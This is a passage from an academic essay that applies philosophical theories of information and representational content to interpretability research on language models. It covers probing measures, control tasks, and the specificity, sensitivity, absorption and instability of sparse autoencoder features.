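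Eliasmith's exclusion doesn't help much here. If we exclude tokens by counting them as part of the network's computation, we can still describe the same sequences by their spelling, which belongs to the text outside the network. The software that divides text into tokens normally divides a given string the same way each time, so the spelling predicts the feature's activity as well as the tokens do. If we exclude spelling too, we may have excluded Arabic script, which is itself a fact about how the text is written.

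For A, B and C, then, the main problem is that the content with the strongest statistical dependence is a list. That this content is about text matters less. The problem is more serious for features that people name after things in the world. Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature was active on pictures of the bridge as well as on text about it. The bridge is what the words and pictures have in common, which resembles Eliasmith's point about the sound and smell of a dog. But a long list of word sequences and pixel patterns would still match the feature's activity at least as closely as the bridge does. To prefer the bridge, we have to appeal to its simplicity or to what the network does with the feature.

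Artiga and Sebastián argue that Rupert's restriction to natural kinds, which might remove the lists of candidates, faces a dilemma. If photons or types of neuron count as natural kinds, they remain candidates. If they don't, the theory implies that no one can represent them, although people plainly do. They think Rupert probably faces the first difficulty, because he counts any kind that is useful in a successful non-intentional science. "Arabic script" might not qualify as a natural kind, if marks on a page are Arabic letters because of how people intend to use them.

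Artiga and Sebastián suggest appealing to function. A state might have the function of representing something distant even though it correlates more strongly with something near. They acknowledge that this proposal needs much more detail, and that if it succeeds, it will be unclear how much the account still depends on information.

### Shared and multiple contents

Choosing the strongest dependence also requires states and contents to match one to one. Artiga and Sebastián point out that two mixtures of light can have the same effect on the eye and so look the same. If one mixture is even slightly better at triggering a brain state, this rule implies that the state represents only that mixture. They also describe cases in which sight and hearing both track the path of a moving object. On Usher's second comparison, only the sense whose activity makes that path more probable can represent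 it.

This second difficulty is serious for sparse autoencoders, which often divide a subject among several features. Suppose another feature is active on exactly the 400 Arabic tokens that ours misses. Arabic script is certain given the new feature's activity but only 76% probable given ours. If A, B and C are the candidates and these two features are the only states, Usher's definition implies that the new feature represents Arabic script, although it is active on only 5% of Arabic tokens. It also implies that our feature, which is active on the other 95%, represents Arabic-script sports reports. Training a larger dictionary could therefore change a feature's content even if the feature stayed the same.

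Rupert suggested allowing a state to have several contents when a few kinds trigger it at roughly equal rates and everything else triggers it at much lower rates. This rule would suit the neuron mentioned earlier that was active on several unrelated kinds of text, if its response rates to them were similar. Artiga and Sebastián object that the same rule would make the predator's state mean "bee or dronefly". We can't tell from equal rates whether a state has two contents or has one and is often wrong.

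Finally, Artiga and Sebastián object that these theories specify which content a representation has but don't explain what makes something a representation. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, has since offered an explanation. The gap matters for the test of non-trivial content, because a feature in an untrained network also has a strongest correlate. A feature active only on "papers" passes Usher's first comparison easily, and does better on it than our feature does with Arabic script.

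In Eliasmith's full theory, the strongest dependence determines only what a neural state refers to, and the state's content also depends on how the brain uses it. He imagines a state that occurs whenever something blue is in view but that the brain never uses to pick out blue things. An observer could use the state to detect blue, but Eliasmith thinks it would be odd to say that it means "blue" to the animal.

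## What does a probe measure when it finds information in activations?

Eliasmith's observer could detect blue from a brain state that the brain never used to pick out blue things. A researcher with a probe is in much the same position. If the probe predicts a property well from a network's activations, the researcher usually concludes that the activations contain information about it. Mutual information is the obvious way to make this precise, but it is a poor measure of what a probe finds, for two reasons.

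### Why no layer adds information

Mutual information can't increase along a causal chain, as we saw earlier. For the same reason, running X through any fixed procedure f can't increase its mutual information with a property Y:

I(f(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

By the data-processing inequality, recoding X cannot increase its mutual information with Y. If we can always undo the recoding, the mutual information stays the same, because if it had decreased, undoing the recoding would increase it.

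Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this to BERT, an early language model. Let S be a sentence and T a property of one of its words, such as its part of speech. If BERT never gives two different sentences the same activations, we can in principle work back from the activations to the sentence, so

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S).

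BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, because the sentence can be recovered from them. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that a list of arbitrary serial numbers, one for each sentence, would contain just as much.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different sentences always produce different activations. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved something similar for decoder-only transformers, which include GPT-2 but not BERT. If such a network starts from random weights, two different texts have zero probability of producing the same final activations, both before training and after any finite amount of it. The proof relies on mild mathematical conditions, and coarse rounding can break the result. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran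 billions of comparisons on six models without finding a match, and they recovered exact texts from a layer's activations by trying vocabulary items one by one at each position.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that a transformer's components are not one-to-one for arbitrary numerical inputs, so models are invertible only over a restricted set of inputs. Probing studies use ordinary text, so this qualification does little to weaken the argument.

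In the running example, our uncertainty about whether a random token is in Arabic script is about 0.067 bits. The text determines the answer, so it carries all 0.067 bits. Under the conditions of the theorem, every layer of the network also carries all 0.067 bits, trained or not. The Arabic-script feature's activity carries only 0.054 bits, because reducing a whole layer to "active" or "inactive" discards information. Mutual information therefore completely fails the test of non-trivial content for whole layers.

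Pimentel and colleagues argue that the most accurate probe gives the best estimate of mutual information, however complicated the probe is, because a probe's average error in bits can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains given the activations. They accept that we would learn only about language from a perfect probe, since the activations contain whatever information the sentence contains.

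Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments showed that real probes measure only the information they can extract, which can be less than the activations contain. The experiments compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. BERT's activations should contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's vectors, because they identify the word. Yet the estimate for BERT was higher in only five of eleven languages, and in Basque it was 0.06 bits lower. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should work out what makes information easy to extract.

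### Information for a limited predictor

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes an answer. Suppose we intercept an opponent's encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who can't.

Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a fixed class V of predictors, such as all linear ones. A predictor gives a probability to each possible value of Y. Its loss is −log2 of the probability it gave to the correct value, so a confident mistake is expensive. Let Hᵥ(Y | X) be the lowest average loss that predictors in V can reach when they see X, and Hᵥ(Y) the lowest they can reach without it. The usable information is the difference:

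Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | X)

The class V has to include predictors that ignore X, so seeing X never makes the best loss worse. If V includes every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If V is smaller, processing X can increase usable information, as decrypting a message does. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

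Suppose two activations in a network, *a* and *b*, are each 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability. A token has some property exactly when one of them is 1 and the other is 0, a relation called exclusive-or. Together they determine whether the token has the property, so they carry 1 bit of mutual information about it.

A linear predictor computes a score, w₁a + w₂b + c, and converts it into a probability. It should give high scores to (1, 0) and (0, 1) and low scores to (0, 0) and (1, 1), but both pairs of scores have the same sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2c. Any weights that improve the predictions for some cases worsen them at least as much for others, so the best linear predictor gives a probability of one half in every case.

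| Predictor | Best loss without the activations | Best loss with them | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, sees a and b | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Nonlinear, sees a and b | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Linear, sees a, b and their product ab | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The last row works because a + b − 2ab is 1 when the token has the property and 0 when it doesn't. A later layer that computes *ab* therefore adds no mutual information but makes 1 bit available to linear predictors.

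Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, defined a version for single cases, called pointwise V-information. Let g be the best predictor in V that doesn't see the input, and g′ the best one that does. For an input x whose correct label is y, the pointwise information is

log2 [g′(y | x) / g(y)].

This is the log-ratio measure with the predictors' probabilities in place of the true ones. The two agree if V includes every predictor. If a predictor's only input is whether our feature is active, a token in Arabic script on which the feature is active has a pointwise value of 6.57 bits, equal to its log-ratio. In the exclusive-or example, each case has a log-ratio of 1 bit but a pointwise value of 0 for linear predictors.

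Pointwise values average to the usable information, just as log-ratios average to mutual information, and a single value can be negative. In a dataset of sentences labeled for grammaticality, "Wash you!" scored −4.6 bits. The correct label was "ungrammatical", and the model that read the sentence gave that label about one twenty-fourth as much probability as the model that hadn't read it.

The domain still matters. Ethayarajh and colleagues would expect "That was great!" to have a different value among restaurant reviews than among movie reviews, even with the same class of predictors.

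### Has the probe just learned the task?

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed a practical form of this problem by asking whether a successful probe reveals structure in the activations or has simply learned the task. They trained probes to label parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, another early language model. For comparison, they created a *control task* by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

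| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is hardly more accurate than the linear one on real tags but is far better at memorizing. Selectivity can also change how we compare layers. Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). Probes may have been more accurate on the first layer partly because words were easier to identify from it.

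Pimentel and colleagues objected that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, and that memorizing words is part of knowing a language, so a probe shouldn't be penalized for doing it well. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions another assumption, that activations can't contain random tags and that the tags must therefore come from the probe. A probing method that had seemed selective on other tests reached 74.48% on random tags. The assumption is false in terms of mutual information, because activations that identify a word also determine its random tag.

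Hewitt and Liang's control task is a useful test of the trivialization problem. Being a word to which they gave the tag "adverb" is an arbitrary condition, yet a linear probe could identify such conditions from the activations with 71% accuracy. Restricting the class of predictors makes arbitrary conditions harder to read from the activations but does not exclude them.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagined that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first batch without compression. Both then train identical probes on that batch, and Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch. They repeat this with larger and larger batches. Sending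 a label takes −log2(p) bits, where p is the probability the current probe gave that label, so the total is low if the probe learns from few examples.

On ELMo's bottom layer, where a word's vector doesn't depend on its context, a standard probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But sending the random tags took a code of 302 kilobits, while the real tags took only 173. Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy was higher on the random tags eight times, but the code was never shorter for them. Another version of the code, which counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, gave similar results.

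This method measures how easily a probe can learn from examples, which Shannon's theory omits. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) explains that Shannon's theory takes the true probabilities as given, so seeing more examples adds no information. A probe has to learn from examples, and some activations make this easier than others.

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version that kept its trained word vectors but had random weights in the layers above. In a larger part-of-speech task, sending the labels took 462 kilobits with the word vectors alone, 294 with the first random layer and 192 with the first trained layer. Random mixing of neighboring words accounted for more than half of the total saving, and training accounted for the rest.

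Researchers often want to know what a layer adds to the word itself. They used to train one probe on the layer, another on the word vector, and subtract one score from the other. Hewitt and colleagues noticed that this counts against a layer that has lost some information about the word, even if it has gained information about the context. Their method, conditional probing, gives one probe both the word vector B and the activations R. A second probe receives B with zeros in place of R. The difference in their losses estimates

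Iᵥ(R → Y | B) = Hᵥ(Y | B) − Hᵥ(Y | B, R).

In RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, a probe on layer 4 alone left 0.117 bits of uncertainty about parts of speech, and a probe on layer 7 alone left 0.126. When the probes also received the word vector, both left 0.109 bits. The information that seemed to be lost by layer 7 was only what the word vector could supply.

### Controls since 2025

These methods are still current. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses description-length probing, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends control tasks. The review treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a property. This seems too strong, because a control can detect only the shortcut it was designed to detect.

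Recent controls are more specific. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict whether a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when researchers patch it into the model by inserting the saved activations. Early states worked more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. In one control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, so position alone can't explain their success. The average margin was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

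*Before the Choice* (2026), which examines whether models represent their choices in advance, interprets a probing result partly by comparing it with how well a predictor could reconstruct the same property without the activations. This comparison matters because the input already determines the activations, so finding a property in them doesn't show that the network has discovered anything new. It is especially important when studying choices, because the prompt may already make the choice predictable.

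*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers a reason for choosing linear predictors. It describes activations in terms of roles, such as "subject of the sentence", and the items that fill them. Linear probes can be constructed directly from this structure. If a network stores information this way, the success of a linear probe reflects how the network organizes that information, as well as the researcher's preference for simple probes.

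Research outside probing also takes the observer's limits into account. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from a dataset. The measure excludes content that the observer can't predict, such as the output of a good pseudorandom number generator, even though a short program can produce it.

### Data, abilities and users

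Usable information looks like a graded form of natural information, because it depends on how activations and properties vary together rather than on convention. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls it an "observer-relative generalization of Shannon information". Once we have chosen the predictors and the domain, the amount doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Scarantino claims the same modest objectivity for his own account.

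Scarantino makes information relative to background data, but what people can learn from a signal also depends on what they can work out. Suppose our background data include the public key for a basic form of RSA, a standard method of encryption. An encrypted message and the key together determine the original text. By the ordinary rules of probability, the original text then has a probability of 1, so the encrypted message carries as much information as the original would. Xu and colleagues wanted to avoid this result. Scarantino could reply that it isn't rational to be certain of something nobody can calculate, but he would then need a different theory of probability.

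The exclusive-or example shows more simply how having data differs from being able to use it. Learning only that *a* is 1 leaves the probability of the property at one half. If the background data already include *b* = 0, the same discovery raises the probability to 1. A linear predictor receives both numbers but can't use one as background for the other. Conditional probing allows information to be relative to both background data, which B supplies, and ability, which V describes.

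Millikan's view, on which information is for a particular user, is closer. To apply it to a network, we would choose predictors that resemble the part of the network that uses the activations. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) recommend almost exactly this in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*. Their probe has the same design as an attention head, the component that lets a transformer combine information from different words. They estimated that an average English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its grammatical structure, and their probe could extract up to 28.0 of them from BERT. An untrained network with BERT's design gave no comparable result, so this measure comes closer to passing the test of non-trivial content than mutual information does.

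The probe, however, was free to learn whatever weights suited the task. Its 28.0 bits are what some possible attention head could extract, whereas Millikan required a correlation to have influenced an actual user. No single head in BERT itself produced anything much like a grammatical tree. We can't solve this by letting V contain only the network's actual next layer, because that layer produces more activations, not probabilities for "noun" and "verb", and someone would have to train a further predictor to translate them. *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that probing measures whether information is available, not whether the network uses it. Other experiments are needed to test whether it does.

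### The property comes from the researcher

Naming a feature is the reverse of probing, because we start with a direction and want to know its content. We could try to adapt the method by limiting V to predictors that see only whether the feature is active, then comparing how much information they can extract about each candidate content.

The candidates differ in how much information there is to extract, so it seems fairer to compare the share that is usable. Pimentel and colleagues (2022) calculate such a share by dividing usable information by mutual information. If the text determines whether each condition holds, the figures for our feature are as follows.

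| Candidate | Information in the whole layer | Usable from the feature's activity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Arabic script | 0.0672 bits | 0.0542 bits | 81% |
| B: non-Latin script | 0.2864 bits | 0.0424 bits | 15% |
| C: Arabic-script sports report | 0.0062 bits | 0.0033 bits | 54% |
| Arabic script without the 400 tokens on which the feature is inactive | 0.0644 bits | 0.0565 bits | 88% |

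Among the three original candidates, A scores clearly highest. But the gerrymandered condition in the last row scores higher still, and the list of the 10,000 active tokens would score 100%. Restricting the predictors can't rule out these alternatives, because it limits how we read the activations, not which properties we try to read from them. A researcher who tested only Arabic script would get 81% and wouldn't learn that another candidate scored higher.

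## What do measurements of learned features show about what they indicate?

The table for the running example records exactly when the feature is active and what script every token is in. Researchers who study a real feature start without this information, so they have to decide what to count as the signal and find a way to tell whether a candidate condition holds on millions of tokens.

### What counts as the signal?

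We have counted the feature as active whenever its value is above zero, but we could also consider how strongly it is active. Suppose it is weakly active on 3,000 of the 10,000 tokens where it is active, and strongly active on the other 7,000.

| Signal | Tokens | Arabic script | Other non-Latin script | Latin script | Share of all Arabic tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any activity | 10,000 | 76% | 22% | 2% | 95% |
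| Weak activity | 3,000 | 25% | 68% | 7% | 9% |
| Strong activity | 7,000 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 86% |

Strong activity is a much better sign of Arabic script than activity in general, but it occurs on fewer Arabic tokens. Weak activity makes it likely that the token is in another non-Latin script, though it still raises the probability of Arabic script about 31-fold, compared with 16-fold for the other scripts. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a practical case of the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections. Shutting down an AI system whenever its "code error" feature was very active would cause too many false alarms, because the feature is active on many things that aren't code errors. Raising the threshold would miss some real errors.

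If we use the exact value instead of a band and record it to enough decimal places, most values will occur only once. Each condition then has a probability of 0 or 1 given such a value, as happened when we treated every token as its own state. Shea's version of his definition for signals that vary by degree suggests that it is better to ask whether stronger activity goes with a higher probability of Arabic script for the same reason throughout the range.

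Other features in the dictionary can also affect when the signal occurs. In an autoencoder that keeps only the k largest values for each token, a feature may be inactive just because k other features had larger values.

A projection can also be negative. Sparse autoencoders never give a feature a negative value, but researchers who find a direction with a probe have to decide what a large negative projection indicates. It might indicate the opposite of the property they trained the probe on, or something unrelated. If a direction had large positive projections on Arabic text and large negative ones on Korean text, researchers who ignored the sign couldn't tell from a large projection which of the two languages the text was in.

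Every direction also has close neighbors. If activations vary equally in all directions, the correlation between the projections on two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. At 10 degrees the correlation is about 0.98, so the two projections carry almost the same information about everything. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, but features seem to follow a similar pattern. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared features from two autoencoders for GPT-2. Among pairs of directions with a cosine above 0.5, the cosine accounted for 87% of the variation in how similarly the two features were active.

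Correlation therefore gives a group of neighboring directions nearly the same content. This is fine if we only want a name, since one name will suit them all. But it is a problem for Usher's second comparison, in which we look for the network state that makes a condition most probable. One direction in the group would rank first by a tiny margin, and a new sample of text could change which one.

### Specificity and sensitivity

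In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's researchers asked two questions about each feature they examined closely. When the feature is active, does the condition usually hold? When the condition holds, is the feature usually active? The answers are the feature's *specificity*, P(condition | active), and its *sensitivity*, P(active | condition). Many machine-learning researchers call them precision and recall. (In medicine, "specificity" means the share of people without a disease who test negative.)

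Specificity is the degree of coincidence discussed earlier, and sensitivity is the quantity that Usher's first comparison and Rupert's theory maximize. By the identity behind the log-ratio, specificity divided by sensitivity equals P(condition) / P(active), so the two can differ greatly when the condition is much rarer or much more common than the activity. Our feature has a specificity of 98% and a sensitivity of 19.6% for non-Latin script, compared with 5% and 100% for Arabic-script sports reports.

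Anthropic's researchers put more effort into measuring specificity than sensitivity. They mainly wanted to show that a feature, unlike many neurons, did not respond to a mixture of unrelated text, and high specificity for one rare context is enough to show this. But someone who concludes that a text contains nothing harmful because a feature is inactive is relying on the feature's sensitivity.

### A real Arabic-script feature

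The feature behind our running example came from a transformer with a single layer and a dictionary of 4,096 features. To find out when it was active on Arabic script, Anthropic's researchers needed an automatic test for Arabic script, which they called a proxy. They gave each string of text s the score

log [P(s | Arabic script) / P(s)].

This was easy to estimate because Arabic characters occupy well-defined blocks of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. The score is the log-ratio measure applied to the text itself.

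Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose with the strength of the activity, from 25% when the feature was barely active to 98% when its value was above 5. Even the faintest activity therefore made Arabic script about 190 times as probable as it was across all training tokens. If content requires only probability raising, "Arabic script" is a content of the feature at every level of activity, but if the condition must also be likely, it is a content only at stronger levels.

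The feature also missed some Arabic text. In a random sample, it was inactive on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". When the software split an Arabic character into two tokens, the feature was typically active only on the second. A different feature, specific to Arabic script, was active on exactly those five prefixes, and a third was active on the first tokens of split characters.

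Over 40 million tokens, the feature's activity had a correlation of 0.74 with the proxy, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relation. This number reflects specificity, sensitivity and the strength of the activity. If we treat activity as either on or off, the correlation for a rare feature and a rare condition is roughly the square root of specificity times sensitivity. By this measure, our invented feature has a correlation of 0.85 with Arabic script, 0.43 with non-Latin script and 0.22 with Arabic-script sports reports. Like mutual information, the correlation is highest for the name a human reader would choose. It also has the same weakness, because it rises to 0.87 if we narrow "Arabic script" to exclude the 400 tokens on which the feature is inactive.

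A low correlation can reflect a flaw in the proxy rather than in the feature. Anthropic's researchers also studied a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, and its correlation with their proxy was only 0.38. They attributed this to the proxy, which also counted hexadecimal strings, while the dictionary had a separate feature for those. A feature for DNA sequences had a correlation of 0.8 with its proxy, and when the two disagreed, the researchers nearly always judged the feature to be right. For example, the proxy excluded sequences with spaces between groups of letters, but the feature was active on them.

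These judgments seem sensible, but they depended on which condition made sense as a category as well as on correlation. The researchers adjusted the condition to fit the DNA feature because the result was still something a biologist would call DNA. They did not adjust "Arabic script" to "Arabic script except the prefix 'al-'", though this would have fitted the Arabic feature better.

### Scoring descriptions automatically

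Proxies work only for conditions that are easy to define, and Anthropic's researchers note that one for text about fantasy games would be hard to write. So one of the researchers also rated 412 bands of activity from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for feature bands and 0 for neuron bands, and the researchers considered any score above 8 quite interpretable.

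The rater's interpretations fit stronger activity better than weaker activity. The researchers suggest that a learned direction may lie at a slight angle to the one they wanted to find, which would partly explain the poorer fit at low values.

Rating every feature by hand would take too long, so researchers usually rely on the automatic scores described earlier, which measure how well a language model predicts a feature's activity from a written description. In Anthropic's version, Claude made 540 predictions for each feature, and the score was the rank correlation between predicted and actual activity. Half of the examples came from across the whole range of activity, because testing only the strongest examples can hide a feature's ambiguity.

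The choice of inactive examples matters as much. Suppose we test descriptions of our feature on equal numbers of active and inactive tokens, and the model applies each description perfectly. The table gives the share of correct predictions for each of three sources of inactive tokens.

| Description | Random inactive tokens | Inactive tokens in other non-Latin scripts | Inactive Arabic tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
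| Arabic script | 88% | 88% | 38% |
| Non-Latin script | 97% | 49% | 49% |
| Arabic-script sports report | 52.5% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Arabic script without the 400 inactive tokens | 88% | 88% | 88% |

The description "non-Latin script" scores best when the inactive tokens are random, because few of them are in Greek or Chinese, so the broad description rarely leads to a wrong prediction. Testing it on inactive tokens in other non-Latin scripts reveals that it is too broad. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar test. Two language models write descriptions and test each other's, using up to 50 active examples from across the range of activity and 50 random inactive ones. A harder version uses inactive examples on which a feature with a similar direction is active.

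Harder examples are a clear improvement, but they bring back the problem of gerrymandered conditions. The nearest neighbors of an Arabic-script feature will often be other Arabic-script features, like the one for "al-". If the inactive examples come from those neighbors, "Arabic script" scores badly, and a description that excludes the Arabic text on which the feature is inactive scores best. Choosing the inactive examples amounts to choosing a domain, and that choice can determine which description scores best.

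### Features that absorb other features

The gap at "al-" resembles the feature absorption described earlier. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed that such gaps are common and explained why training produces them. They looked for features that indicate a word's first letter, which is easy to check. For each letter, they trained a probe on the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and found the autoencoder feature most closely aligned with the probe. None of the autoencoders identified first letters as well as the probes did.

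One feature seemed to indicate words that start with S. Its F1 score, an average of specificity and sensitivity that is high only when both are high, was 0.81. Yet it was inactive on the word "short". Another feature, which was active on "short" and its variants, supplied the S direction instead. Its direction was only slightly aligned with the probe for S, with a cosine of 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's. But its activation on "short" was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

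Training favors this arrangement because it penalizes the sum of the feature weights, which the arrangement reduces. Suppose s is a direction of length 1 for "starts with S", and t is another, at right angles to it, for "short". A network's activation is s on most words that start with S, and s + t on "short". An autoencoder with directions s and t needs two features to rebuild the activation for "short", each with a weight of 1, so the weights sum to 2. If (s + t)/√2, which also has length 1, replaces t, the autoencoder needs only that feature, with a weight of √2, or about 1.41, and the feature for S must be inactive on "short". Reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so the second set of directions has the lower total penalty.

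Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect in a simulation with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with a more general one, the learned version of the general feature failed to activate in those cases. They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. Larger dictionaries and stricter limits on the number of active features made absorption worse. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it excludes cases where several features together absorb another.

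Most accounts of natural information are compatible with this result, because they depend on what is probable when a signal occurs. Even if a feature is inactive on "short", its activity can still be an excellent sign that a word starts with S. Absorption is a bigger problem for accounts based on the strongest dependence, because "starts with S, except 'short'" matches the feature's activity better than "starts with S" does. Absorption also makes a feature's inactivity a poor sign that a word doesn't start with S.

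The calculation also suggests a way to defend the direction as a signal. Each feature has a decoder's direction, which we have been calling the feature's direction, and an encoder's direction, which determines when the feature is active. In our calculation, the encoder can create the gap by using s − t, which gives 1 for the activation s and 0 for s + t. But the decoder's direction is still s, and the projection of s + t on s is 1. If the signal is a large projection on the decoder's direction, it occurs on "short" too, and the gap disappears.

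In this simple case, then, the gap comes from the autoencoder's encoder, not the network. The probes classified "short" as starting with S, which supports the same conclusion about Gemma. However, when many directions overlap, a plain projection will also pick up activity unrelated to S, so using one may replace gaps with false positives.

The limit on active features also affects the balance between specificity and sensitivity. Autoencoders that allowed few active features tended to learn first-letter features with high specificity and low sensitivity, while those that allowed many tended to learn ones with low specificity and high sensitivity. Engineers can therefore shift what a feature's activity indicates by adjusting this limit, without changing the network.

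### Measuring sensitivity without a description

Measuring a feature's sensitivity usually requires naming the condition it indicates, so if the feature is inactive when it should be active, the name may be wrong. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured sensitivity without naming the condition. They showed a language model 15 passages on which a feature was active and asked it to write 10 similar ones. The feature's sensitivity was the share of the new passages on which it was active.

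Most of the 2,061 features tested, from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B, did well. But of the 1,347 features whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 in an automated test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. A feature can therefore have a good description score and still fail to activate on most passages of the kind it seems to indicate.

The new passages that failed to activate the feature probably did not fail because they were too unlike its real examples. Human judges compared passages with the real examples without knowing where the passages came from. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83% of those that had activated it, though the samples were small (62 and 24 passages).

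Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with about a million. Before testing, Tian and colleagues removed rare features and features that were often inactive on shortened versions of their own examples. This excluded 51% of features from the smaller dictionaries and 79% from the largest, so the averages cover only the remaining features, which are probably simpler.

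These results are evidence against the names people would give the insensitive features, but the features may still have some precise content. A feature may respond to a detail that human judges overlook. Its content, judged by strongest dependence, would then be a condition nobody has thought of. Tian and colleagues also found that adding automated descriptions to the language model's instructions made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. They suspect that the descriptions are sometimes too general, which we would expect if tests with random inactive examples favor broad names.

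### Dictionaries of different sizes

When engineers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, a feature often splits into several. The smallest dictionary in *Towards Monosemanticity*, with 512 features, had one feature for base64. The next, with 4,096, had three. One was active mainly on letters and another on digits. The third responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text, a pattern Anthropic's researchers did not notice at first.

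The researchers optimistically suggested that there may be an ideal set of very specific features, and that a small dictionary summarizes groups of them. "Base64" and "base64 digits" would then both be correct names at different levels of detail, as "bird" and "sparrow" can be for the same animal.

Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries merely add detail. They moved features between autoencoders for GPT-2 with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. If adding a feature from a larger dictionary improved a smaller one's reconstructions, the smaller dictionary had been missing something. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in the 768-feature dictionary. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to the nearest direction in the smaller dictionary was only about 0.3.

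Other features in the larger dictionaries seemed to be combinations. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with colored shapes. A small dictionary might have three features for colors and three for shapes, so describing a blue square would take two. A larger one might have nine features, one for each combination, so describing it would take only one. To look for such combinations, they trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It broke the direction for "Albert Einstein" into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E.

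The evidence for these parts is good but incomplete. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only about 55% of the variance in the directions.

A theory based on correlation can account for the "Einstein" feature. If the feature is active on mentions of Einstein, its activity raises the probability that Einstein is mentioned, however its direction is composed. But the theory doesn't determine which features to treat as signals. In the shapes example, "blue", "square" and "blue square" are all good names for features in one dictionary or the other, and the theory gives no basis for choosing between the dictionaries. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

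*DECODE* (2026) reports that some of the features produced by splitting don't correspond to any meaningful part of the original concept. Each can look clear when examined alone, so tests that score one feature at a time don't detect the problem.

### Different random seeds

Even at a fixed size, a dictionary depends on the *seed*, which sets the random numbers that training starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the seed. They paired features across the two autoencoders so that the paired directions were as similar as possible overall. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with cosines of at least 0.7.

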